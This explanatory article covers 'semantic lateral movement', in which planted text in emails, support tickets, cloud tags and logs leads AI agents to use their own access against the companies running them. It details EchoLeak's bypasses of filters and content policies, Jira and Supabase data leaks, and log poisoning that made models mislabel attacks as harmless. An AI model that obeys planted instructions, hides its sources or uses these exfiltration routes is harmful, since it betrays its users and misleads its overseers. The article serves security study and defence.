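# Semantic lateral movement: how attackers can reach a company's trusted systems through what its AI agents read

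## What semantic lateral movement is

Semantic lateral movement is a way to attack organisations that use AI agents. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent acts on that text, using its own access to do something in a system the attacker could not reach directly. In security, "lateral movement" means an intruder spreading from one system to others inside the same organisation. Here the movement is "semantic" because it relies on what the text means to the agent, so that step does not require a software flaw or a stolen password.

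A customer of an online shop could place an ordinary order on its public website and use the comments box to tell the company's AI assistant to do something its employees wouldn't want. The website saves the order and comment in the company's database, where they look like any other business data. Some days later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise recent orders, and it reads the comment. The assistant also has access to back-office systems, such as those for customer records or refunds. If it follows the customer's instructions, the customer has acted inside the back office without logging in to it. The cloud security company Orca Security sketched this case in *Post-Exploitation at Scale*, a February 2026 post about Open Mercato, an open-source framework for sales and business-management software. Orca labelled it an attack hypothesis, so it isn't a report of an actual incident.

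### Agents, tools and delegated authority

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often with little human review. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email send or a shell command. The Australian Cyber Security Centre released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US cyber agency CISA and four other national agencies or centres. The guidance similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to software systems so that it can plan and act without human intervention.

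*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the loop in which this happens. The model receives its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. It proposes an action by naming an operation and its parameters, such as sending an email with a given address and text. Ordinary software then passes the action to the system that carries it out, which may be a local function, a cloud service or a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The software appends the result to the context, and the model proposes the next action.

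The model therefore chooses each tool call based on its context, rather than following a sequence written in advance. By the second turn, that context includes whatever the first tool returned. The order comment enters the context this way, as part of the answer to a query the employee requested.

Delegated authority is the set of permissions an agent holds on behalf of a user or a service. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) lists what this means in practice: a payment key, a mailbox, an access token for the customer database, and a credential for the company's infrastructure. According to the *Lateral Movement* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

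The conditions on these permissions are harder to write down than the permissions themselves. In an example from *GreyZone* (2026), an agent in a shared workspace may read private information to help someone entitled to it but must not disclose it to another participant. Removing the agent's access would not solve this, because the agent needs it to help the first person. As *Bounded Agents* points out, agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents. Authority then passes from agent to agent with no person in between.

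### Why a model cannot reliably tell who wrote a sentence

The model receives everything in its context as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. That stream includes the company's standing instructions, the employee's question, the fetched orders and the customer's comment.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text, because it only predicts the next token.

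This makes possible indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model is the attacker. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and a single poisoned document can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

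Developers label each part of the stream with special markers that identify it as standing instructions, a user's request, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Training is supposed to make the model obey the user and treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps track of those labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only how the label itself changed the activations. They then gave the model text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output, as happens when someone hides a command in a web page.

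Across four models, the classifier put the average probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20 per cent. If the labels had determined the result, the classifier should have reported "tool" nearly every time.

The same measurement predicted whether an agent would carry out a command. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a secret file, using the same command each time and changing only the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70 per cent of the time when it registered as most user-like.

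Models don't obey every planted sentence. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands succeeded only 0 to 2 per cent of the time on all but one of the models. Adding forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised success to between 56 and 70 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had refused the plain commands because of training on familiar attacks, and had little ability to tell where the text came from. They ran the classifier on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains open whether the largest models identify authorship better. The labels have some effect, but not enough to serve as a security boundary.

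### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story about a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system received the request from the compiler, found that the compiler had permission, and let it overwrite the billing records.

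The user never had permission to change that file. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output to its own directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler the extra permission.

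Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would pass the capability with the request, and the compiler would write the debugging output using only that token's permission.

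A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. The shop's assistant plays the same role as the compiler. The customer supplies text, the assistant makes a request, and the back office checks the assistant's permission and finds it valid.

The two cases differ at least in degree. Tymshare's user could choose one parameter, a file name, while an attacker who gets text in front of an agent may influence which tool the agent calls and with what arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* describes an adversary who "controls content, not code" and who wants, for instance, to change a payout account or send a refund to the wrong destination.

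David C thinks it is a difference in kind, because developers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and its operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. This is a judgement about the future rather than a proof, and David C puts it less strongly elsewhere in the same post, writing that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

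### Movement by network, by identity and by text

MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders use against conventional systems, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. In the network form, an intruder who controls one machine looks for other machines it can reach, finds one running a service with a programming error, and exploits that error to run code on it. The intruder needs a connection to the target and a flaw in the target's software.

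In the identity form, the intruder doesn't need to exploit a flaw. The intruder steals a user's credential, such as a password hash, an access token, a browser's session cookie or a ticket from Kerberos (a widely used login system), and uses it to access the next machine as that user. This works because the receiving system checks the credential but cannot verify who is presenting it.

Semantic lateral movement requires neither of these to cross a trust boundary inside the organisation. The attacker changes what an agent reads, and the agent uses its own access to carry the attacker's request across the boundary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the identity case, token theft, separately from the agent case, the confused deputy. In token theft, the attacker takes a credential and replays it from a different context, whereas with a confused deputy, "the agent is authorized; the use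 is not intended."

The words "at the crossing" matter because an attack may well include conventional steps before or after it. An intruder might first exploit a server to reach a field worth writing in, or might use the agent to fetch a password and then log in with it.

Prompt injection becomes semantic lateral movement when the attacker's text has an effect in a system the attacker could not reach directly. This test is more useful than asking whether the text crossed a trust boundary. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) defines trust boundaries as interfaces "across which assumptions about integrity, confidentiality, or authorization may fail", and its seven examples include the one between an agent and the content it reads. Taken literally, that definition would make every indirect injection a crossing. A job candidate who hides a line in a CV and gets a better score has carried out a prompt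 injection but not lateral movement, because the CV went to the scoring system and the effect stayed there. If the same model could also query the personnel database, and the hidden line made it copy salaries into its report, that would be lateral movement, because candidates have no access to that database.

The crossing can be slow. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that an agent may read tainted text long after someone wrote it, in a scheduled task or a later session, or that a different agent may read it. The order comment can sit in the database for weeks, and for that whole time the attacker's foothold is a few sentences in a field that the company invited the public to fill in.

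### Rival names and what they cover

"Semantic lateral movement" is not a standard phrase. Several groups described the pattern in early 2026 using their own terms, which differ in scope.

Orca Security calls it "AI-induced lateral movement", or AILM, and presents it as a third dimension after network and identity. Orca defines it as "post-exploitation", meaning that the attacker has already broken into something and then pivots through the organisation's AI layer. Its main demonstration starts from that position, with text planted in the labels on cloud machines. The order comment doesn't fit that definition well, because the customer hasn't broken into anything. Orca also uses the term loosely, applying it to planted text that leads an assistant to recommend a malicious link to an employee, which is closer to phishing through the assistant.

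In *AI agents as attack pivots* (4 March 2026), the security consultant Christian Schneider prefers the term "agent-mediated lateral movement" and gives it the narrowest of the definitions. The attacker must inject instructions through content, use the agent's legitimate, authenticated connections, and pivot between systems that have no direct trust relationship. Schneider calls the arrangement that makes this possible a "trust bridge", in which only the agent connects a low-trust input to a high-trust system. His definition excludes attacks that misuse automation software through its programming interface or a badly configured workflow. Of the published terms, this is the closest to semantic lateral movement as defined above.

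In a January 2026 paper, Brodt and colleagues use the plain term "lateral movement" for the sixth of seven stages in what they call the promptware kill chain, where "promptware" means prompts that behave like malware. Their definition is by far the broadest. It covers spread from one agent to another within an application, from an assistant to other applications on the same device, and from one user or device to another. If an email assistant copies the attacker's instructions into its outgoing mail and so infects the recipients' assistants, they count that as lateral movement even if the recipients all have different employers. They also include the case where one application stores poisoned data that another later reads, and the order comment fits that case.

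Two other terms focus on one agent influencing another. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) uses "agency propagation", which it describes as lateral movement through inherited identity, where a compromised agent uses its legitimate credentials to get trusted peers to do the harmful work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* uses "trust-based lateral movement" for a low-capability agent influencing a more capable one, but says only that this "resembles" lateral movement. MITRE's ATLAS entry is based on the target instead, and covers an adversary's movement, by any means, through an AI environment towards targets such as model registries and training pipelines.

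The exact phrase "semantic lateral movement" appears, for example, in Hermes Codex's *AI Security Research*, an anonymous and undated web page. The page uses it for one step in an illustrative scenario, the message in which a hijacked support agent passes a request to a billing agent. This is evidence that the phrase is in use, but of little else. This sense is also narrower and would exclude the shop's assistant, because that example involves only one agent.

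## Outside messages that reach internal records: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Jira

Anyone can email a company's employees, and many companies let the public file support tickets. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that an attacker could use such a message to reach internal records once an AI assistant read it. One group used an email to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the other used a support ticket to attack Atlassian's Jira. Neither attack has a publicly known victim.

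### EchoLeak: an email among the company's documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's files and messages. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker obtain some of that material by sending a single email. Aim Security's research department, Aim Labs, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by Aim's head of research, Ravia (2025), is the main first-hand account. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral (2025), is a later academic case study of the attack. They worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it. They mention "our tests" of possible defences, but state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments.

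Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context along with the question. The search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, and it can read only what the employee asking is allowed to read. These restrictions don't keep out text from strangers, because strangers can send email to the mailbox Copilot searches.

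The attack started with a text-only email to an employee, who didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, its search would select the email as relevant. The model then received the question, the email and some internal documents together. Instructions in the email directed the model to find the most sensitive information in this material and put it in a web address in its answer.

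The attack depended on Copilot's search selecting the email. Aim's researchers wrote the email to look relevant to many ordinary workplace questions, and Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. He gives no retrieval rate, so it is hard to know how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

The attack could leak anything in the model's context, which Ravia lists as the chat history, the material Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is only part of what the employee could open. A question about parental leave would presumably bring in mostly personnel policies, while one about a planned acquisition would expose much more. Reddy and Gujral suggest a wider reach than Ravia describes when they write that the email could coerce Copilot into "accessing internal files".

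Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. This closely resembles Hardy's compiler example, with the email in place of the file name.

### The protections that stood in the way

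Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to screen incoming content for planted instructions. It was meant to stop them before they reached the model. Aim's researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, with no mention of AI. Ordinary work email is full of requests, so these didn't stand out. Ravia considers such emails "inherently difficult" to detect, though not impossible, and adds that good training data for these classifiers is scarce.

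The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so its only output was the answer on the employee's screen. A web address can carry data, because the server it points to can record the whole address when a browser requests it. Copilot's software therefore removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link, and the researchers used an equivalent notation that it missed.

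The employee would have had to click a link, but the browser loads images automatically, and the same gap in the filter let them through. The next obstacle was the page's content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load images from. The list excluded the attacker's server but included many of Microsoft's own services.

The researchers looked for a listed service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams without that condition. The employee's browser would contact Teams, and Teams would contact the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

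Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, and a citation to the email could have alerted the employee. But the email contained an instruction not to cite it, which Copilot followed. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Each of these protections checked one feature of the attack, such as the wording of the email, the notation of the link or the domain of the image, but none checked whether text from outside the company was controlling what Copilot did with internal documents.

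### What Microsoft changed, and what came back

Reddy and Gujral date the first partial fixes to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

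Reddy and Gujral describe two changes. Copilot began removing images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. The first change makes it harder to get data out. The second can keep outside text from mixing with internal text, but it can also make Copilot less useful, since employees often want answers that draw on email from customers and suppliers.

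Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, includes a CISA assessment from 14 June 2025 that lists exploitation as "none". Any attack would have run through Microsoft's own service, so Microsoft was best placed to look for one, and outsiders can do little to check its answer. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is true in that the researchers attacked a product in commercial use.

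Other researchers have since found new ways to get data out of Copilot. In June 2026, Microsoft assigned a vulnerability number to SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis had found in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reported that the flaw could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files, but only after the victim clicked a crafted link to a real Microsoft domain.

Aim's team, now Cato AI Labs, published a closer successor to EchoLeak on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that start with an email and need no click. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Copilot retrieved the unopened email when the employee made a normal request, as in EchoLeak. The data then left through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code. Microsoft's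 documentation said that outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, was blocked, but the block failed.

Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no exploitation. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying this because it sells AI security products. But Microsoft had to block three more ways of getting data out about eighteen months after the first fix, and all three attacks got in the same way EchoLeak did. This suggests that the 2025 changes blocked particular ways of getting data out but left Copilot liable to follow instructions in an outsider's email.

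### A support ticket in Jira

Jira Service Management is Atlassian's software for support desks. A company's customers file tickets through a portal, and its support engineers handle them in a system that also holds internal records. In May 2025, Atlassian released an MCP server that lets an AI assistant work with Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's software for shared documents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, quotes Atlassian's description of the server as able to summarise work, create issues or pages and carry out multi-step actions, all within existing permissions.

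On 19 June 2025, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks published an attack on this arrangement (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025, *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*). In their demonstration, an outsider files a ticket that contains instructions for an AI. A support engineer then handles the ticket using Anthropic's Claude, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. Claude follows the instructions, collects internal Jira data that the outsider should never see, and writes it into the ticket. The outsider never connects to the server and only has to read the reply.

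The table shows whose permissions apply at each step.

| Step | Permissions used | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider files a ticket | The outsider's | Creating a ticket in the portal |
| The assistant reads the ticket | The engineer's | Reading customers' tickets |
| The assistant collects internal data | The engineer's | Reading internal records |
| The assistant writes the data into the ticket | The engineer's | Replying to customers |
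| The outsider reads the ticket | The outsider's | Reading replies to their own ticket |

Each step of the attack was within the permissions of the account used for it, so Atlassian's assurance about permissions held but didn't prevent the attack. Nothing checked whether data from internal records was allowed in a field that a customer can read. A support engineer routinely makes that judgement. Here the assistant had the engineer's access, and the customer's text determined whether internal data went into that field.

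Waizel and colleagues note that the same thing can happen when a bot or automated integration handles the tickets. The permissions then belong to a service account, and there may be no engineer watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as an anonymous outside user, so the attacker doesn't need to be an existing customer.

The demonstration shows that the path exists but gives little evidence of how easy it is to use. Waizel and colleagues report no success rate, and they don't say in their written account whether the engineer's software asked for approval before writing to the ticket. They also found many companies with public Jira portals through a web search. This gives an idea of how many places an attacker could send a ticket, but not of how many of those companies have an assistant that reads the tickets. Neither Cato nor Atlassian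 has described a real attack of this kind.

Whether this counts as lateral movement depends on where the boundary between systems is drawn. Schneider's narrow definition requires two systems with no direct trust relationship, so it would probably exclude this case, in which the customer's ticket and the internal records are in the same product. The distinction matters less for an outsider, because the portal gives customers access only to their own tickets, and the rest of Jira is as inaccessible to them as a separate server would be.

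### Atlassian's response

The closest thing to a public response is an undated notice from Atlassian, *A note to Atlassian customers*, which doesn't mention Cato or the demonstration. In it, Atlassian calls the use of AI assistants through MCP "a customer-elected action" and warns that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". Atlassian suggests that customers give the AI as little access as possible, require a person to approve any action that changes data, vet the sources of their tools and keep logs. The notice announces no change to the server. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the demonstration includes no comment from Atlassian.

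Atlassian's response was very different from Microsoft's, partly because the two companies control different parts of their systems. Microsoft operates Copilot's search, its model service and the page that displays the answer, so it could change all of them on its own. Atlassian supplies only the server, and the company using it chooses the assistant and the model. Atlassian can fairly argue that the model's error happens in someone else's software. But its server carries both the request for internal data and the reply to the customer, so it is one of the few places where someone could block a reply that follows such a request.

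### What the employee has to do

EchoLeak takes effect only when the employee asks Copilot a question, although researchers call it a "zero-click" attack. Reddy and Gujral assume in their threat model that the victim does this at least occasionally.

The Jira attack needs an engineer or an automated process to handle the ticket with an AI assistant. This is a more specific action than the email attack requires, but also a more predictable one. The attacker can expect the company to read the ticket, because support staff are supposed to deal with every ticket, although they may not use an assistant. The email attack depends on the search selecting the attacker's message from everything else in the mailbox.

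Training employees could not easily prevent either attack, because asking Copilot about a project and summarising a ticket are what the companies bought these tools for. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak.

The employee has more chance to stop the Jira attack than EchoLeak. In the Jira attack, the assistant has to call a tool to write to the ticket, and software can ask the engineer to approve that call. In EchoLeak, the data leaves when the browser loads an image, which people don't expect to have to approve.

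### How the data gets out

EchoLeak sends the data to a server that the attacker controls. This leaves an unusual address in the browser's traffic, but the request goes to a Microsoft domain and would be easy to overlook. The Jira attack doesn't need an outside server. The data moves from one part of Jira to another and the attacker reads it in the customer portal, so a company that monitored only its outgoing network traffic would see only what looks like a customer checking a ticket.

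A third variant, ShadowLeak, leaves even less for the company to see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers this attack, which used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might both have no record of the request. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. It too was a research finding, with no known use against victims.

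Salesforce had a similar problem with customer records. The security company Noma found that an outsider could plant instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, which companies use on their websites to collect enquiries from potential customers. Salesforce stored the enquiry as customer data, and its Agentforce AI agent could later read the enquiry and leak other records. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, and reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025).

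Salesforce's fix also focused on stopping data from leaving. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that by 8 September Salesforce had restricted Agentforce to sending data to a list of trusted addresses and had regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. The advice in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* includes checking existing leads for unusual submissions, because planted text could already be in the database. A list of trusted addresses would not stop the Jira attack, in which the data never goes to an outside address.

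### Read-only and read-write access

In EchoLeak, Copilot could read the employee's mail and files but could not send messages. The assistant in the Jira demonstration also had write access. A demonstration against the database company Supabase helps test whether read-only access is safe.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company General Analysis, in which a developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets in a Supabase database. One customer's ticket contains instructions, and the assistant follows them by reading a private table of access tokens and copying its contents into the ticket, where the customer can see them. Supabase can restrict which rows of a table each user may see, but the assistant connects through a role that bypasses those restrictions. As in the Jira attack,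 the attacker submits a ticket, and the assistant uses someone else's permissions to copy private records into it.

Willison points out that a read-only connection would have blocked this attack, because the assistant could not have written to the ticket. In its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase agrees that the risk is real and reports no known leak from a customer's database through MCP. Supabase had tried adding warnings to query results that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase's current documentation recommends the read-only setting by default. This setting runs queries as a database user who cannot write, and also switches off other tools that make changes, such as those that deploy code or create projects.

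Read-only mode stops the assistant from altering data and prevents data from leaving through the database itself, but the assistant can still read everything its role can read. Supabase writes that prompt injection remains its main concern even in this mode. If the same assistant can also send email, use another service or show images in its answers, the data may leave that way. EchoLeak worked against an assistant with read-only access to company data because the page that displayed the answer could make web requests. Even when one connection is read-only, someone still has to check everything that can happen to the assistant's output.

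Write access creates a risk beyond data theft, because the assistant can put an attacker's link inside a system that employees trust, under a colleague's name. Waizel and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which an intruder takes over a business partner's email account and files a request through the partner's Jira portal. When a product manager answers it with an AI-generated reply, the assistant adds a comment to every open issue in the company, with a link to a fake Confluence page. An employee clicks the link, malware installs itself, and the intruder steals passwords and spreads further, all by methods familiar to security teams.

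Read access can also give an attacker write access indirectly. The private table in the Supabase demonstration held access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords to log in to other services. An attacker who obtained a working token could use it directly, with whatever rights it carried. Those could include the right to write, even if the assistant itself had read-only access.

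## Cloud tags that reach a security assistant: Orca's demonstration

Orca Security's scenario from February 2026 starts with an intruder who has already broken into one part of a company's cloud and wants to reach the rest, whereas EchoLeak and the Jira attack start with a message from an outsider. Of the cases so far, Orca's is the closest to lateral movement in the strict sense. But Orca tested only the later part of the scenario, and the test did no damage.

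### The scenario and the test

In the scenario, the intruder takes over a program that the company uses to divide its cloud costs between teams. The intruder tries to reach other machines over the network and fails. The program's only useful permission is to edit tags, the short labels that companies attach to cloud servers, often to record which team is responsible for each. The intruder writes instructions into a tag, hoping that the security team's AI assistant will read them.

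Orca tested this on Prowler, an open-source platform that checks cloud accounts for security problems. Its assistant, Lighthouse AI, answers questions about the results. Orca's researchers set up their own copy of Prowler and gave it read access to the servers in a demonstration account on Amazon's cloud. They planted the tags themselves, ran a scan, and then used the assistant.

Orca's researchers tried three instructions, each more intrusive than the last. The first made the assistant reply like a pirate, a common and harmless way to check whether planted text has any effect. The second made it list its tools in its answers. The third made it call one of those tools and show the output.

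The tool in the third test lists the cloud providers Prowler supports. According to Prowler's *Tools Reference*, it reads a catalogue that needs no login, so an attacker could get the same list directly. The call is still evidence of a weakness, because a tag on a server caused an action the user hadn't asked for. But the output appeared in the user's chat, and Orca describes no way for the intruder to see it.

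Orca assumed that the attacker had already broken in and had permission to edit tags. These assumptions are plausible, since companies do give software permission to edit tags. It is less clear whether an engineer's question would lead the assistant to the attacker's tag in a company with thousands of servers. Orca gives no success rate and doesn't name the model in its written account.

There is less evidence for the hypothetical attack on Open Mercato, the business platform in the order-comment example. In January 2026, Open Mercato added an assistant that works with the platform's data through MCP. Orca reports no unauthorised tool call or changed business record there.

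Schneider describes both cases more strongly than Orca does. In the attack on Prowler, the assistant called a tool that Prowler had given it, which reads Prowler's catalogue and doesn't touch the customer's cloud. But Schneider writes that the attack made the assistant use tools "beyond its intended scope", and lists "cloud API calls" as the result.

### What serious harm would have required

Orca warns that such attacks can lead to stolen credentials and remote code execution, but concedes that making an agent print text on a screen "isn't scary" until the agent can act on outside systems.

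Prowler's assistant had little power to act. In documentation from mid-2025, Prowler said the assistant could only make read requests and could not retrieve stored secrets. It also had no tools for changing the company's cloud, even if the company's credentials allowed changes. Prowler's *How It Works*, which covers the open-source version, also says the assistant cannot modify data.

The table compares what several kinds of harm would require with what the assistant had.

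| Harm | What the assistant would need | What it had in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a server or its network rules | A tool that changes cloud resources, and credentials that permit the change | No such tool, and read access only |
| Stealing credentials | Access to stored secrets, and a way to send them out | No access to Prowler's stored secrets, and no demonstrated way out |
| Running the attacker's code | A tool that runs commands | No such tool in Prowler's documentation |
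| Removing a warning from Prowler | A tool that edits Prowler's own records | Read-only access, according to Prowler |
| Sending an engineer to a malicious site | The ability to include a link in an answer | This ability |

Only the last of these was within the assistant's reach, and it would still depend on the engineer following the link.

Prowler has since given more authority to the version of the assistant it hosts for paying customers. According to Prowler's *Overview*, that version still cannot change cloud resources, but it can disconnect a cloud account from Prowler and mute security findings. Muting could help an intruder keep using a weakness by hiding the warning about it. The engineer might notice, because the chat shows each tool call and Prowler keeps an audit trail of rules that mute specific findings.

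Companies can also connect other agents to Prowler's tools. The full list in the *Tools Reference* includes some that export scan results to a storage bucket or change a user's role. An agent with those tools and permission to use them would be a much more serious target than the one in Orca's test. There is no known public test of planted tags against these newer tools, or reply from Prowler to Orca's findings.

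### Tags, logs and alerts as low-trust sources

Staff or internal software normally write the tags in a company's own cloud account, whereas people expect support tickets and emails to contain text from strangers. Anyone with permission to edit a tag that an agent reads can put text in front of that agent. This permission can look harmless because a tag usually doesn't affect how a server runs.

Prowler's mid-2025 documentation told customers that the assistant might send tags to OpenAI, whose model it used, depending on the user's question. This was in an answer about data privacy, which did not discuss whether tags could carry instructions to the assistant.

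Logs are easier to reach than tags because an attacker can write to them without breaking in. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that security logs record text chosen by attackers, such as web addresses, attempted usernames and the text a browser sends to identify itself. Even a failed attack can leave its text in the log, and this can happen when the logging system is secure and its records are accurate.

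Application errors create a similar opening. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that an error message often includes the input that caused the error. Any user who can trigger an error may therefore be able to write to a cloud log without any permissions in the cloud account.

Google had to fix a flaw of this kind in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for its cloud customers. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes the attack. An attacker could send a web request containing instructions, and the assistant could follow them when a user later asked about the logs. The instructions were easy to miss because the user had to open an extra panel to see the full log entry, according to Tenable's advisory.

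Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), lists many places to check, including firewall logs, intrusion alerts, error trackers, fraud alerts, vendor bulletins and the mailboxes where employees report phishing. Many of these exist to collect information about hostile activity, so an agent cannot do its job without reading text that attackers may have written.

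Automated filters can miss this text too. Shah tested several products that detect prompt injection on 32 planted log entries. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log text.

### Why attackers would want the security team's agent

A security agent may need access to logs, vulnerability scans, identity records and maps of the network. Based on that access, Schneider argues that an attacker who compromised the agent would learn what the company can and cannot detect and how it responds to attacks. Orca's test revealed only the assistant's list of tools and a public list of cloud providers, and both appeared only on the user's screen.

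An intruder can also benefit just by making the agent give a wrong answer. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model that had no tools and could only classify logs, summarise them or recommend a response. They generated artificial log entries and planted text in 120 malicious ones for each test condition.

When the model had no defences, false claims of authority made it label 68 per cent of the malicious entries as harmless. Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions never made it label a malicious entry as harmless. Summaries were easier to manipulate. In 96 per cent of cases, text that imitated the structure of the log made the model accept the attacker's verdict, omit the attack or play it down. Restricting the model to fixed answer formats reduced this to 38 per cent.

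These figures come from one older model and artificial logs, so they don't give a failure rate for current security products, but they show that removing an agent's tools doesn't make its answers safe to rely on. If the agent reports an attack as routine traffic, an analyst may close the case, which gives the intruder more time even though the agent changed nothing. In a smaller test from 2025, LevelBlue, another security company, used a planted log entry to make an AI analyst report the wrong source address for a web request.

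### Agents that can make changes

Other researchers have tested agents with the write access that Prowler's assistant lacked. Many of these are operations agents, which investigate and may repair faults in a company's computer systems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an attack that planted text in monitoring data and succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average against agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes planted monitoring data that led agents to compromise their own server clusters. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked those attacks without harming normal performance.

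Shah gave eight models, acting as cloud debugging agents, log entries that presented harmful commands as fixes. The agents had tools for running commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it took effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2 per cent of trials.

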